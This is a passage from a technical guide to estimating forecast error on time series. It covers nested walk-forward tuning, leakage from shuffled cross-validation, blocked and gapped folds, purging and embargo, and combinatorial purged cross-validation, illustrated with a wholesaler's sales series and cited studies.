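4. Forecast the block set aside in step 1, and record the loss.
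5. Move the outer origin forward and start again.

With an outer origin at December 2023, the inner tests would cover 2021, 2022 and 2023. The analyst would use the results from these years to choose the number of lags, then refit on 96 months and forecast 2024. For the 2025 forecast, 2024 would become a fourth inner test year. The reported estimate includes only the losses from the outer blocks.

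The chosen number of lags may differ between outer blocks, which is acceptable because the estimate describes the whole procedure, including the tuning. To prepare the model for 2026, the analyst runs the inner procedure once more on all 120 months. The main drawback is computing time. With ten settings and outer test blocks for 2023, 2024 and 2025, the backtest requires 93 fits.

Vollmer and colleagues used a version of this procedure for the London hospitals. They trained on four years of data, tuned on the next 730 days and tested on the last 730. A tuning period, like a test period, can be too short. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, using whichever settings had worked best on the previous day gave an average error of 12.50 patients at Charing Cross, while using the settings with the best average over the tuning period gave 10.68.

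A reported result can be biased even when the models were tuned on separate data. The error of 14.27 at St Mary's was the lowest of 30 combinations of model and refitting interval on the test period, so it probably makes the best combination look slightly more accurate than it is. To get an unbiased figure, an analyst would have to choose among the 30 combinations on the tuning data as well.

### Using in-sample losses to reduce noise

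The usual walk-forward estimate does not use each model's losses on its own training data. *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity* (Staněk, 2021) showed that including these in-sample losses can make the estimate more precise without making it optimistic.

Suppose the analyst fits one model on months 1 to 96 and tests it on months 97 to 120, then fits a second model on months 25 to 120. If the last 24 months had unusually large shocks, the first model's test losses will be high. The second model will also fit those months poorly, even though it was trained on them.

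The first model's average loss on the last 24 months of its own training data, months 73 to 96, estimates how poorly the second model should fit the test months in a normal period. Subtract this average from the second model's in-sample average loss on the test months. Under stationarity, the difference is zero on average, but it tends to be positive when the test period was unusually hard. Subtracting part of this difference from the average test loss therefore removes some of the noise without adding bias.

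Staněk's estimator extends this idea to all the in-sample losses and calculates the best weight for each. In an illustration with 20 observations, each of the four test losses has a weight of 0.25, and the in-sample losses for the same periods have weights of about −0.2 each. Smaller positive and negative weights on earlier periods offset the noise that the correction introduces. Staněk proved that, for a stationary series, the ideal weights give the lowest variance of any unbiased weighted sum of the losses. In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights, which makes the gain somewhat smaller.

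In simulations with a strongly autocorrelated series, the variance fell to about 40 percent of its usual value when a third of the data was used for testing, and to about 10 percent when a tenth was used. However, the estimator does not correct for small training sets. It estimates the loss of a model fitted on a window of the length used in the test, and this loss is normally higher than the loss of a model fitted on all the data.

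Staněk also used it on the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition to predict the losses of two standard automatic methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, on the final stretch of each series. Compared with the usual estimate, it reduced the mean squared error of these predictions by 13.0 percent for exponential smoothing and 10.6 percent for ARIMA. The final stretches were short, so the losses on them were noisy, and Staněk thinks the reduction would be about twice as large if measured against the true expected loss. The predictions improved even though 90 percent of the series had a trend, which violates the assumption of stationarity. There was no clear improvement on the daily series.

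The new estimate helped much less in choosing between the two methods. It identified the method that later did better 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for the usual estimate. Staněk chose the weights to estimate each method's loss precisely, and suggests that weights designed for comparing methods might do better.

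## How shuffled cross-validation lets the future into training

In shuffled nine-fold cross-validation of the sales table, the model that predicts July 2020 trains on most of the months before and after it. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) point out in *Evaluating time series forecasting models* that shuffling is common but not essential to cross-validation. Blocked cross-validation leaves out the shuffle, so each fold is an unbroken stretch of time.

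Training on later months makes the error estimate too optimistic only if the model can use those months to predict the test month. That depends on the model's inputs and on how the data behave.

### Interpolation instead of forecasting

Suppose the monthly shocks in a random walk are independent and have variance σ². A forecast's error is the sum of the shocks that occur after it is made, so the error variance is σ² one month ahead and 12σ² twelve months ahead.

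A model that has the values on both sides of a hidden month can predict that month better by averaging them. The error is then half the difference between the shock into the hidden month and the shock after it, with variance (σ² + σ²)/4, or σ²/2.

| Task | Error variance | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a month from both neighbours | σ²/2 | 0.71σ |
| Forecast one month ahead | σ² | 1.00σ |
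| Forecast twelve months ahead | 12σ² | 3.46σ |

An analyst who needs twelve-month forecasts but scores the model on months filled in from both neighbours will get a root-mean-square error that is 4.9 times too small. With ten random folds, each neighbour has about a 90 percent chance of being in the training set, so both are there about 81 percent of the time. When one is missing, the model can use the next month beyond it. Averaged over all cases, the error variance is about 0.54σ², so the root-mean-square error is still 4.7 times too small for a twelve-month forecast.

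The same thing happens in the sales series, even though sales tend to return to their mean. Filling in a month from its two neighbours gives an expected squared error of 22, compared with 36 for the best possible one-month forecast and almost 100 for the best twelve-month forecast.

Hewamalage and colleagues say that shuffling changes the task from forecasting to filling in missing values. They add that some forecasting methods cannot properly handle the gaps that random folds leave. Exponential smoothing, for example, works through a series one step at a time.

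A model also needs some way to identify the neighbouring months, such as a date input. If a random forest has the month number as an input, its trees can group March 2020 with February and April and predict something close to their average. A regression on one lag cannot do this. Its only input is the previous month's sales, which a real forecaster would also have, and its two coefficients cannot store the values of individual months. K-fold cross-validation is therefore harmless for some autoregressions.

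Inputs that change slowly can indicate when a record was taken. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) estimated the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from records taken every second. The inputs included speed, wind, waves and the ship's depth in the water, but no past fuel use. The models estimated current fuel use rather than forecasting it, but the choice of split matters in the same way. Each model trained on 80 percent of the records, drawn either at random or from the start of the period.

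| Model | R², random split | R², time-ordered split | Error, random split (litres per hour) | Error, time-ordered split (litres per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17 | 188 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23 | 169 |
| Ridge (penalised linear regression) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77 | 65 |

R² is the share of variance a model explains, and a negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the test mean. Under the random split, nearly every test record had a training record from a second earlier or later, with almost the same inputs and fuel use. The tree methods, unlike the linear model, could copy the fuel use from that record, so the random split favoured the wrong model. Repeating the random split ten times changed the errors by less than 0.1 litres per hour, so agreement between random splits is not evidence that their error estimates are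 accurate.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Conditions in the last fifth of the period could have differed from earlier ones, and tree methods cannot predict values outside the range they trained on. On a separate later test period, the two tree methods rarely predicted less than 400 litres per hour, although actual use often fell well below that. Chittamuru and colleagues also note that the leak is worse when records are closer together in time, so it affects daily reports less.

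### Learning a new level from later months

Shuffling also hides the error caused by changes that nobody could foresee. The competitor that opened in January 2021 reduced average sales from 200 to 170. A forecaster who predicted 200 for late 2021 would have an expected squared error of 1,000, of which 900 comes from the missed drop and 100 from ordinary variation. Under random folds, most of 2021 is in the training set, and predicting a hidden month from the average of the other eleven gives an expected squared error of about 60.

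Shuffling lowers the measured error of even the one-lag regression in this case. After the competitor opens, the constant in the sales equation falls from 40 to 34, while the coefficient on the previous month's sales stays at 0.8. A model fitted only on months before the opening then forecasts 6 units too high on average, which doubles its expected squared error from 36 to 72. A model fitted on a random mix of months from before and after the opening has an expected squared error of about 39 in the later period.

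The figure of 39 is about right for 2026 if average sales stay at 170, because the 2026 model will also train on both periods. If drops like this keep happening, 39 is much too low, because the training data in a shuffled test already reflect every drop.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect of time order on classification tasks. Roth compared walk-forward tests with random splits of the same sizes to cancel out the effect of small early training sets. Both were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

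Across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, the random splits raised AUC by 0.023 on average. That average is a poor guide to any one dataset, since only 57 percent of them showed any increase. For credit-card fraud, the increase was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on all 284,000. On 92 currency datasets, the average difference was −0.006; Roth had expected no effect there because exchange rates have little pattern to exploit.

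### Targets that span several months

Overlapping targets can make pure noise look predictable. Suppose each row's target is the total of the next twelve monthly changes in a price, where the changes are independent and have variance σ². Past data cannot help predict this total, so the best forecast from past data has an error variance of 12σ². But the total that starts in March shares eleven of its twelve months with the total that starts in February, and eleven with the one that starts in April. The average of those two neighbours predicts the March total with an error variance of only σ². If shuffling puts both neighbours in the training set, a model that finds and averages them will seem to explain 92 percent of the variation.

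This gets worse as the target covers more months, because the error variance of the neighbours' average stays at σ² while the error variance of a forecast that uses only past data grows with each added month.

A date input lets the model identify training rows close in time to a test row, but so do many ordinary inputs. For example, the average change over the past twelve months differs little from one row to the next, so a random forest or nearest-neighbour method that uses it will often match a test row to the training rows just before and after it, whose targets are almost the same.

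### Shocks shared by several series

Random folds can also leak information between series, even when all the series cover the same dates. If the wholesaler tracks 20 parts that all follow the sales rule, each shock might have a component shared by all the parts that accounts for half of its variance of 36. With ten random folds, when one part's sales for a month are in the test set, the training set contains that month's sales for about 17 of the other 19 parts. A model with a date input can estimate the shared component from these rows, which reduces its expected squared error one month ahead from 36 to about 19.

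Rainfall is a real example, since a wet day usually affects many places at once. In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) predicted next-day rain from 618,650 daily records at 35 weather stations in Bangladesh. One random forest had only the station and the date as inputs. Its AUC was 0.889 on a random split, but 0.835 when it was trained on data up to 1999 and tested on 2005 to 2014. The benchmark, each station's long-run frequency of rain for the time of year, scored 0.847 on the random split and 0.859 on the later years. The forest therefore beat the benchmark by 0.042 on the random split but fell short of it by 0.024 on the later years.

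The random split had put about 80 percent of the other stations' records for the target day into the training set. To see how much such records could improve predictions, Alve and colleagues gave a boosted-tree model the average rainfall at the other stations on the target day. This raised its AUC in the time-ordered test from 0.849 to 0.921. Without that input, switching to the random split raised the AUC from 0.849 to 0.867. Neighbouring days at the same station may have contributed to this second increase, since the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the other stations' records.

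A logistic regression on station and date scored no higher on the random split (0.562) than in time order (0.580), because a weighted sum of year, month and day cannot single out one date. When the random forest also had recent rainfall as an input, it scored 0.883 on the random split and 0.879 in time order. But it beat the benchmark by 0.036 on the random split and by 0.020 in time order, so the random split still overstated its advantage.

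Other stations' rainfall is a legitimate input if it was recorded on the day the forecast is made, not the day after. In the time-ordered test, adding it lowered the best boosted-tree model's squared error from 9 percent below the benchmark's to 13 percent below.

Shared shocks can leak into the training data even when whole series are set aside for testing. In *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024) compare ways of splitting panel data, which follow many units, such as counties, over several years. If a model is trained on some counties and tested on others from the same years, the training data still include the effects of any recession that hit all of them. Setting aside whole states has the same weakness. Splitting by date solves the problem. The same counties then appear in both the training and test data, but that does no harm when the aim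 is to forecast those counties. Cerqua and colleagues recommend splitting by county only for estimating outcomes in places that have no data.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports a similar leak in software data. The model predicted which lines of code programmers would remove sooner, and was scored by concordance, the share of pairs it put in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the test set consisted of whole files and 0.72 when the model predicted forward in time. Programmers often add lines to several files in one change, called a commit, and these lines tend to last for similar lengths of time. Keeping all of a commit's lines in either the training set or the test set reduced concordance to about 0.75, so shared commits accounted for most of the difference.

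### Random and blocked folds on tweets

*How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues, 2018) compared random and blocked folds on almost 1.5 million tweets in 13 languages. Native speakers had labelled each tweet negative, neutral or positive. The researchers formed 138 datasets, used several methods to estimate a classifier's accuracy within each one, and then measured its actual accuracy on the tweets that came next, up to 10,000 per dataset. Their main measure, Alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for chance-level agreement. Most scores on the later tweets were between 0.2 and 0.5.

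In the median language, cross-validation with ten random folds overestimated Alpha by 0.046. With ten blocks, it overestimated Alpha by 0.009, or by 0.013 if the blocks could differ in their mix of labels. Training only on tweets from before the test period underestimated Alpha by 0.020 to 0.031, probably in part because there were fewer tweets to train on.

The classifier had no date input and ignored the order of the tweets, so the leak probably came through their text. Retweets, replies and posts about the same event share many words, and shuffling puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

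Blocked folds had significantly smaller errors than random folds in a paired comparison across languages. The 138 datasets are weaker evidence than 138 independent ones would be, because they cover only 13 languages and overlap within each language. A stricter test of all six methods together found no significant differences on the study's other accuracy measure. In English and Portuguese, every method underestimated Alpha, and random folds came closest, presumably because their upward bias offset part of the shortfall.

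### Building the windows before the split

*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* measured how building the input windows before splitting the data changes the error of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one value at a time. In the main setup, the network predicted daily mean temperature from a window of ten earlier days, using 1,462 days of data. The "leaky" version built all the windows and then split them into training and test sets. The "clean" version split the series first and then built the windows inside each part.

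In ten-fold cross-validation, the leaky version's root-mean-square error was 3.7 percent lower than the leak-free version's for forecasts one day ahead and 20.5 percent lower for forecasts three days ahead (2.30 against 2.89). In a holdout test, its error was never more than 2.6 percent lower.

The paper's discussion section attributes the large difference to shuffled folds, but according to its methods section, the ten-fold runs kept the data in order. The comparison is therefore about blocked cross-validation, and both versions trained on days after the test block.

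Much of what the clean version removes is also information a real forecaster would have, so using it is not leakage. If a test block starts on 1 March, the window for that day contains temperatures from late February, which are already known, but splitting first discards this window. Each test block of about 146 days loses its first ten to twelve targets, so the two versions do not test on the same days.

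The real leak is at the other end of the block, where the first training rows after it have test-period temperatures among their inputs. Only about ten of some 1,300 training rows are affected, which seems too few to reduce the error by a fifth. In the leaky version, the ten-fold error was also lower two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), which suggests some other cause, since the more distant day should be harder to predict.

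The paper's preliminary runs test shuffling more directly. After 50 passes through the training data, the LSTM had an error of 1.63 on a random 20 percent of the days and 1.78 on the last 20 percent. The error was 8 percent lower on the random split, but some of that gap may be because the last ten months were harder to predict.

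## When k-fold cross-validation works, and what blocks and gaps add

Shuffled folds sometimes give reliable error estimates, as the one-lag sales regression showed. More generally, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation* that ordinary k-fold cross-validation is usable for a stationary series if the model is purely autoregressive (its only inputs are past values of the series) and its errors are uncorrelated. When these conditions don't hold, blocks and gaps partly correct the error estimates.

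### The argument for autoregressions

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, sets out the algebra behind this result, which goes back to work by Burman and Nolan in 1992. Write a month's sales as m + e, where m is the best possible prediction from earlier sales (40 plus 0.8 times the previous month's) and e is the month's shock. If p is the prediction from a model fitted without that month, the squared error is

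(m + e − p)² = e² + (m − p)² + 2em − 2ep

The argument deals with the terms one at a time:

1. The average of e² is the variance of the shocks, 36, whichever months are in the training set.
2. The average of (m − p)² is the cost of estimating the coefficients instead of knowing them. Correlated errors would make this cost depend on how close the training months are to the test month. With uncorrelated errors that effect disappears, and in a stationary series the cost should be about the same for a hidden month in 2020 as for January 2026.
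3. The average of 2em is zero, because past sales do not predict the shock.
4. The argument assumes that the average of 2ep is also zero, or close to it.

That leaves 36 plus the error added by estimating the model, which is the expected squared error of a real one-month forecast from the same number of training rows. Hewamalage and colleagues note that, for a well-fitted autoregression, filling in a missing month from its lags is the same task as forecasting the next month.

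The errors are uncorrelated only if the model has enough lags, but having too many does not invalidate the argument. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on Stata software for penalised regression, notes that k-fold remains usable for an overfitted autoregression that is not otherwise badly misspecified. Bergmeir and colleagues think this is common in machine learning, where analysts often start with a model that is too large and use cross-validation to limit overfitting.

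Bergmeir and colleagues tested the result on three kinds of simulated stationary series, with 1,000 series of each kind and 200 values in each series. Cerqueira and colleagues, who later repeated the exercise, describe the three kinds as an autoregression on three lags, a moving-average process (in which each value depends on the current and previous shocks) and a seasonal autoregression fitted to monthly accidental deaths in the United States. Bergmeir and colleagues found that k-fold compared favourably with both a holdout and a version of cross-validation that drops training rows near the test rows.

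The repeat gave the same ordering of k-fold and holdout for all three processes. But Cerqueira and colleagues objected that a holdout has only one split point, so they added methods that test from several origins. Walk-forward validation in blocks estimated the error better than any form of cross-validation on the three-log series. It was the worst method on the moving-average series, and the methods differed little on the seasonal series. The simulations show that k-fold beats a single holdout on stationary series, but not that it beats walk-forward validation in general.

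### Lusompa's objection

Lusompa disputes the fourth step. Suppose the analyst leaves out June 2020, a month with a large positive shock. The training set no longer contains June's row, but June's sales are still the input in July's row, and part of the shock carries over into August and later months. The coefficient fitted to those rows therefore depends on June's shock. The prediction for June uses that coefficient, so p and e can be related and the average of 2ep need not be zero.

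Even if shocks are unpredictable from the past, a held-out month's shock is still linked to the training data, because rows for later months contain it. Lusompa gives a regression on one lag as the counterexample, where the candidate model is the true model. Only the last month in the series is exempt, because no later rows contain its shock.

The bias disappears in large samples. As the series gets longer, the fitted coefficient approaches a fixed number, and that number times May's sales is unrelated to June's shock. *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (2017) reaches a compatible result by a different method, showing that under fairly general conditions k-fold estimates for dependent series converge on the true expected loss.

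In a finite sample the bias can differ between candidate models, so it could change which one the analyst picks. Lusompa proves that it exists but does not measure it. For a one-lag regression with a constant and normally distributed shocks, a series expansion suggests that leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one row at a time, underestimates the expected squared error through this term by roughly

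8ρσ² / [(1 − ρ)n²]

where ρ is the lag coefficient, σ² the variance of the shocks and n the number of rows. With the 119 rows that the sales series supplies for one lag, that is about 0.1 on an expected error of 36.6. The estimate itself has a standard deviation of about 5, so nobody would notice. With 30 rows the formula gives 1.3, which is more than half the cost of estimating the two coefficients, although the approximation is also rougher there.

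The 2018 result still holds as an approximation, which is how the paper used the formula. Its simulated estimates already included any bias this term causes at 200 observations, and k-fold still did better than a holdout. The objection matters most for very short series, and probably for models with many coefficients, which are also the cases where analysts most want to use k-fold.

### Underfitting and the residual check

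K-fold cross-validation fails more seriously when the model leaves out something predictable. Suppose the wholesaler forecasts every month with the average of the training months. This forecast needs no lags, so all 120 months are available, in ten folds of 12. The errors are now autocorrelated, like those of the constant forecast of 200.

Shuffled ten-fold cross-validation gives this method an expected squared error of 94, but the average of all 120 months would actually have an expected squared error of 101 for the next month and 107 for a month a year ahead.

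*Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) explains that, for squared loss, cross-validation is too optimistic when the covariance between predictions and outcomes is larger in the test than in actual use. The bias is twice the difference between the two covariances. For the wholesaler's average, the covariance is 6.4 under shuffled folds, because a hidden month usually has training months on both sides. It is 3.3 for a real forecast of the next month, which has training months only before it. Twice the difference is 6.2, which accounts for the gap between 94 and 101.

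Ordinary cross-validation is therefore unbiased, even when the data are correlated, if the test rows are related to the training rows in the same way that future outcomes will be. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) gives the example of a misspecified regression, which violates this condition because its errors contain whatever the model missed and are therefore correlated between the training and test rows.

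The R function CVar, documented by Caceres and Hyndman, combines k-fold cross-validation with a check for this problem. It fits a neural-network autoregression in each fold, with ten random folds by default, and collects the residuals from the test rows. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which adds up the squared autocorrelations of the residuals:

Q = n(n + 2) × [r(1)²/(n − 1) + r(2)²/(n − 2) + … + r(L)²/(n − L)]

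Here r(k) is the autocorrelation at lag k and L is the number of lags, 24 by default. If the p-value is below 0.05, the model is underfitting. The cross-validated error may then be too low, and the documentation advises against using that error.

Its example is a series of annual lynx trappings from 1821 to 1934. In five-fold cross-validation, the root-mean-square error averaged 962, with a standard deviation of 342 across the folds. The test's p-value was 0.45, which is no reason to reject the estimate, but an estimate that varies this much between folds is not very precise.

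Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. With 108 residuals and 24 lags, an autocorrelation confined to a single lag must be about 0.34 for Q to typically reach its critical value of 36.4. Testing only the first lag would lower that threshold to about 0.16, but would miss a leftover seasonal pattern. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend k-fold mainly for short series, where the test has the least power.

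Checking the residuals for autocorrelation also doesn't justify k-fold cross-validation for a model with a date input, because such a model is no longer a pure autoregression. A random forest that uses the date to copy the neighbouring months, for example, may leave residuals with little autocorrelation.

### Keeping the test rows together

In blocked cross-validation with n rows and k folds, fold i tests on rows (i − 1)n/k + 1 to in/k and trains on the rest. With nine folds on the 108-row sales table, the fourth fold tests on rows 37 to 48 and trains on rows 1 to 36 and 49 to 108. The training set has 96 rows, as with shuffled folds, and just as many of them come from the future.

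Unbroken blocks improve on shuffled folds because they put more distance between test and training rows. In a shuffled test nearly every test row has a training row next to it, whereas in a block only the rows near the edges do. Li shows the size of the effect using 3,000 independent random returns. The target in each row was the total of the next 20 returns, and the inputs were moving averages of past returns. The model copied the target of the training row with the most similar inputs. Since nothing was predictable, the correlation between predictions and outcomes should have been zero. It was 0.32 with shuffled five-fold cross-validation and 0.004 with unbroken blocks.

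Li's blocks were 600 rows long and the targets covered only 20, so very few test rows were near an edge. The sales series has much shorter blocks relative to its memory. For the wholesaler who forecasts with the training average, ten one-year blocks give an expected squared error of 103. That is much closer to the true figure for the next month, 101, than the 94 from shuffled folds.

### Leaving a gap

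The other repair drops the training rows closest to the test rows. The simplest version, *h-block* cross-validation, tests one row at a time. To test row t, the analyst trains on

rows 1 to t − h − 1, and rows t + h + 1 to n

so h rows are missing on each side. With h = 0 this is leave-one-out cross-validation. Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed it in 1994, and Chu and Marron had used a similar device three years earlier.

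*hv-block* cross-validation, which Racine introduced in 2000, tests a block of rows instead of a single row. The test set is the 2v + 1 rows from t − v to t + v. The analyst drops h more rows on each side and trains on the remaining n − 2h − 2v − 1. The block moves forward one row at a time, giving n − 2v overlapping tests. Fitting that many models takes a lot of computation, so Schnaubelt and others use a version with k separate blocks and a gap of h rows around each.

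*Modified* cross-validation keeps the random folds and removes every training row within h rows of any test row. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that this can leave too little data to fit the model well. The problem is severe on the sales table. The figures below are for h = 12 and test rows away from the ends of the series.

| Method | Test rows | Training rows | Models to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled nine-fold | 12 at random | 96 | 9 |
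| Blocked nine-fold | 12 in a row | 96 | 9 |
| Blocked nine-fold with gaps | 12 in a row | 72 | 9 |
| h-block | 1 | 83 | 108 |
| hv-block, v = 6 | 13 in a row | 71 | 96 |
| Modified nine-fold | 12 at random | about 5 | 9 |

In modified cross-validation, the gaps around twelve scattered test rows cover almost the whole series, which leaves about five training rows for a regression with thirteen coefficients. The method is practical only when the gap is very short or the folds are very small.

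### Racine's consistency claim

Racine designed hv-block because h-block is not consistent. A *consistent* selection method settles on the smallest correct model as the series gets longer, but h-block still tends to choose models with unnecessary inputs. Shao had proved in 1993 that cross-validation on independent data can be consistent if the test sets grow much faster than the training sets and together form a balanced incomplete block design. In such a design, all rows appear in equally many test sets, and all pairs of rows appear together equally often. Racine stated that hv-block meets the conditions of Shao's proof.

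*hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (Zheng, 2019) shows that hv-block cross-validation is not a balanced incomplete block design (BIBD). The first row of the series appears in only one test block, while a row in the middle appears in 2v + 1. Pairs of rows are even less balanced, since two rows that are far apart never appear in the same block. With ten rows and v = 1, a balanced design would need every row to appear in 2.4 test blocks, which is impossible.

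Zheng checked 64 later papers that cited Racine. Ten repeated the error, and the other 54 did not point it out. The correction leaves open whether hv-block is consistent. In Racine's simulations, hv-block chose the right model more reliably than h-block in large samples.

The claim matters little for a typical backtest anyway. Consistency would require test sets much larger than the training sets, so an analyst with 108 rows might have to train on 20 and test on most of the rest. Few analysts estimating forecast error would do that, because the tested model would be far worse than the one they would use.

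### Purging and embargo

Overlapping targets need a gap even when the underlying values are independent, as in the earlier example of twelve-month totals of price changes. If each target covers H months, two that start d months apart have a correlation of (H − d)/H when d is less than H, and zero otherwise. With H = 12, neighbouring targets have a correlation of 0.92.

*Purging* removes the training rows whose targets overlap those of the test block. For a twelve-month total, that means 11 rows on each side. An *embargo* removes more rows after the block, to allow for dependence that lasts longer than the overlap. Both terms come from López de Prado's 2018 book on machine learning in finance. Li treats them as the same operation, since both increase the distance between test and training rows. By Li's count, they remove about H rows before each test block and H + h after it, where h is the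 length of the embargo.

*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) is a typical application. It divides the sample into equal intervals and tests on each in turn. It drops five days of data on either side of the test interval because both inputs and outcomes are calculated over a window of past data.

Purging before the test block also removes training outcomes that a forecaster would not yet know at the forecast origin, so walk-forward validation needs this part of the gap too.

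### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation gives one test forecast for each row, and joining these forecasts gives one simulated history, or *path*. López de Prado's combinatorial version produces several paths. The analyst divides the data into N groups in time order, tests on every possible choice of k groups, and trains on the rest after purging and an embargo.

The number of splits is the number of ways to choose k groups from N. With six groups taken two at a time it is 6 × 5/2 = 15. The documentation of fynance's *combinatorial_purged_cv*, a Python function, gives the rule for how often each group is tested, which is the number of ways to choose its k − 1 companions from the other N − 1 groups. Here each group has five possible companions, so it has test forecasts from five different models. Taking one forecast for each group gives five complete paths:

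| Path | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+2 | 1+2 | 1+3 | 1+4 | 1+5 | 1+6 |
| 2 | 1+3 | 2+3 | 2+3 | 2+4 | 2+5 | 2+6 |
| 3 | 1+4 | 2+4 | 3+4 | 3+4 | 3+5 | 3+6 |
| 4 | 1+5 | 2+5 | 3+5 | 4+5 | 4+5 | 4+6 |
| 5 | 1+6 | 2+6 | 3+6 | 4+6 | 5+6 | 5+6 |

Each cell shows the split that supplies the forecasts. In path 1, for example, the forecasts for group 3 come from the model tested on groups 1 and 3.

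A trader can then look at the spread of results across the five paths instead of a single figure. pjalgotrader's *Time Series Cross Validation*, a teaching page, calls the method the gold standard for financial models and recommends it for detecting overfitting. The spread shows how sensitive the result is to the choice of training data, but it will usually understate the uncertainty about future performance, because all five paths cover the same outcomes and their models share much of their training data. If the test years were unusually easy to forecast, every path will look good.

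More paths also mean less training data. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten groups and tested on eight at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 paths but leaves each model only two groups to train on, about three and a half years of data. The paper purged 21 days and embargoed another 21, each roughly a business month.

Ten groups with eight tested are also the defaults in skfolio's *CombinatorialPurgedCV*, the Python tool the Hopfield paper used. The purge and embargo both default to zero, so an analyst who does not set them gets the combinations but no purging or embargo, despite the tool's name.

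Gaps remove many training rows here because each split can have two separate test groups. With the 108-row sales table in six groups of 18 and a gap of 12 rows on each side of a test group, testing on groups 2 and 4 would remove all of group 3 from training and leave only 30 training rows.

### How long the gap should be

Li proves a limit on the bias from training on later data, which depends on how close those data are to the test row, however many there are. If no loss can exceed M, the bias at a test row is at most 2M × β(d), where d is the distance to the nearest later training row. β(d) measures how strongly the series up to one date is related to the series from d steps later onwards, and is zero if the two are independent.

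The noise test shows this decline directly. Li dropped a growing number of rows on both sides of each test row and recorded the false correlation:

| Rows dropped on each side | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation reported | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.00 |

The targets covered 20 returns, so a gap of 20 would have been safe by construction, and 14 was enough in practice.

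The span of the targets sets the minimum gap. Beyond that, Schnaubelt's rule is to choose a gap of h steps such that observations at least h steps apart should be independent. Li suggests a gap several times as long as the memory of the process, which is the time dependence takes to fall by about two thirds. For the sales series that is four and a half months. Cerqueira and colleagues instead set the gap to the number of lags in the model, so that the training inputs contain no test outcomes.

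*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) requires a gap longer than the longest input window, the forecast horizon and a margin combined. With windows of up to 60 trading days and horizons of up to 20, it used a gap of 140 days. Each fold has one gap between the training and validation data and another between the validation and test data. Together the gaps take up 280 days, more than the 252 days of validation and test data combined.

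The 140-day gap seems longer than necessary, because the folds run forward in time. A real forecaster would know the inputs from before the test period, so a 20-day gap would be enough to exclude outcomes not yet known when the test period starts. The other 120 days make the training and test data more nearly independent, but they also remove recent data that the deployed model would have.

The wholesaler's average shows the same effect. Adding a 12-month gap to the yearly blocks raises its estimated error from 103 to 109. That estimate is too high for a forecast of next month, whose true error is 101, but about right for a forecast a year ahead, whose true error is 107. The gap before the test block should therefore be no longer than the delay the real forecaster will face, unless the analyst has another reason to want the training and test data to be independent.

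Smaller training sets make the error estimate more pessimistic. For the regression on twelve lags, cutting the training rows from 96 to 72 adds 1.6 to the expected squared error. A well-specified autoregression gains almost nothing from the gaps, which may be why Bergmeir and colleagues found that plain k-fold did better than the version with gaps. Li also notes that the gap cannot be much longer than a fold, about n/k rows, without using up the training data. If the series has a memory much longer than a fold, the analyst has to accept either the leak or very small training sets.

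### Training on the future

Leaving a gap between the training and test data does not ensure that the training data come first. In blocked nine-fold cross-validation, the model is trained entirely on earlier data only when the last fold is the test set. In the combinatorial version, which tests on two of six groups at a time, only the split that tests on groups 5 and 6 is in time order, out of 15 splits. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* lists this lack of time order as a disadvantage of purged cross-validation, and also uses a single split that tests on the later period.

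In a stationary series, the order matters little once the gap is long enough, because the distant future is no more informative than the distant past. It matters a great deal if the series changes. The competitor that opened in January 2021 cut average sales from 200 to 170, so a real forecaster's expected squared error for late 2021 was about 1,000. Blocked cross-validation with a 12-month gap tests 2021 with a model fitted on 2016 to 2019 and 2023 to 2025. Of the 84 training months, 36 are at the new level, so the model predicts 187 and its expected squared error is about 400.

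A longer gap would not solve this, since any training data from after the opening show the new level. Li concludes that an embargo can deal with dependence that fades over time, but that a change in the process requires tests in time order.

Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that if a series has a fixed trend or seasonal pattern, the analyst can forecast that part separately and cross-validate a model of the stationary remainder. Less predictable changes, such as the arrival of a competitor, can't be removed this way.

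## Which method best predicts future error

Blocks, gaps and walk-forward tests each remove one source of error and add another, so theory alone cannot tell an analyst which method to use on a real series. Researchers have therefore tested the methods themselves, mostly with the same design:

1. Set aside the end of a series, usually the last 20 to 30 percent.
2. Run each method on the earlier part to get its estimate, L-hat.
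3. Refit the model on the whole earlier part, forecast the part set aside, and record the actual loss.
4. Subtract the actual loss from L-hat.
5. Repeat this for many series, and compare the methods by the average size of the difference.

Even a perfect method would show some error in this design, because the actual loss is an average over a limited period. If the wholesaler set aside the last 24 months of sales, the twelve-lag regression would have an expected loss of 41.6, but its actual loss would differ from that by about 9.5 on average. This noise affects all the methods about equally and is one reason such studies need many series.

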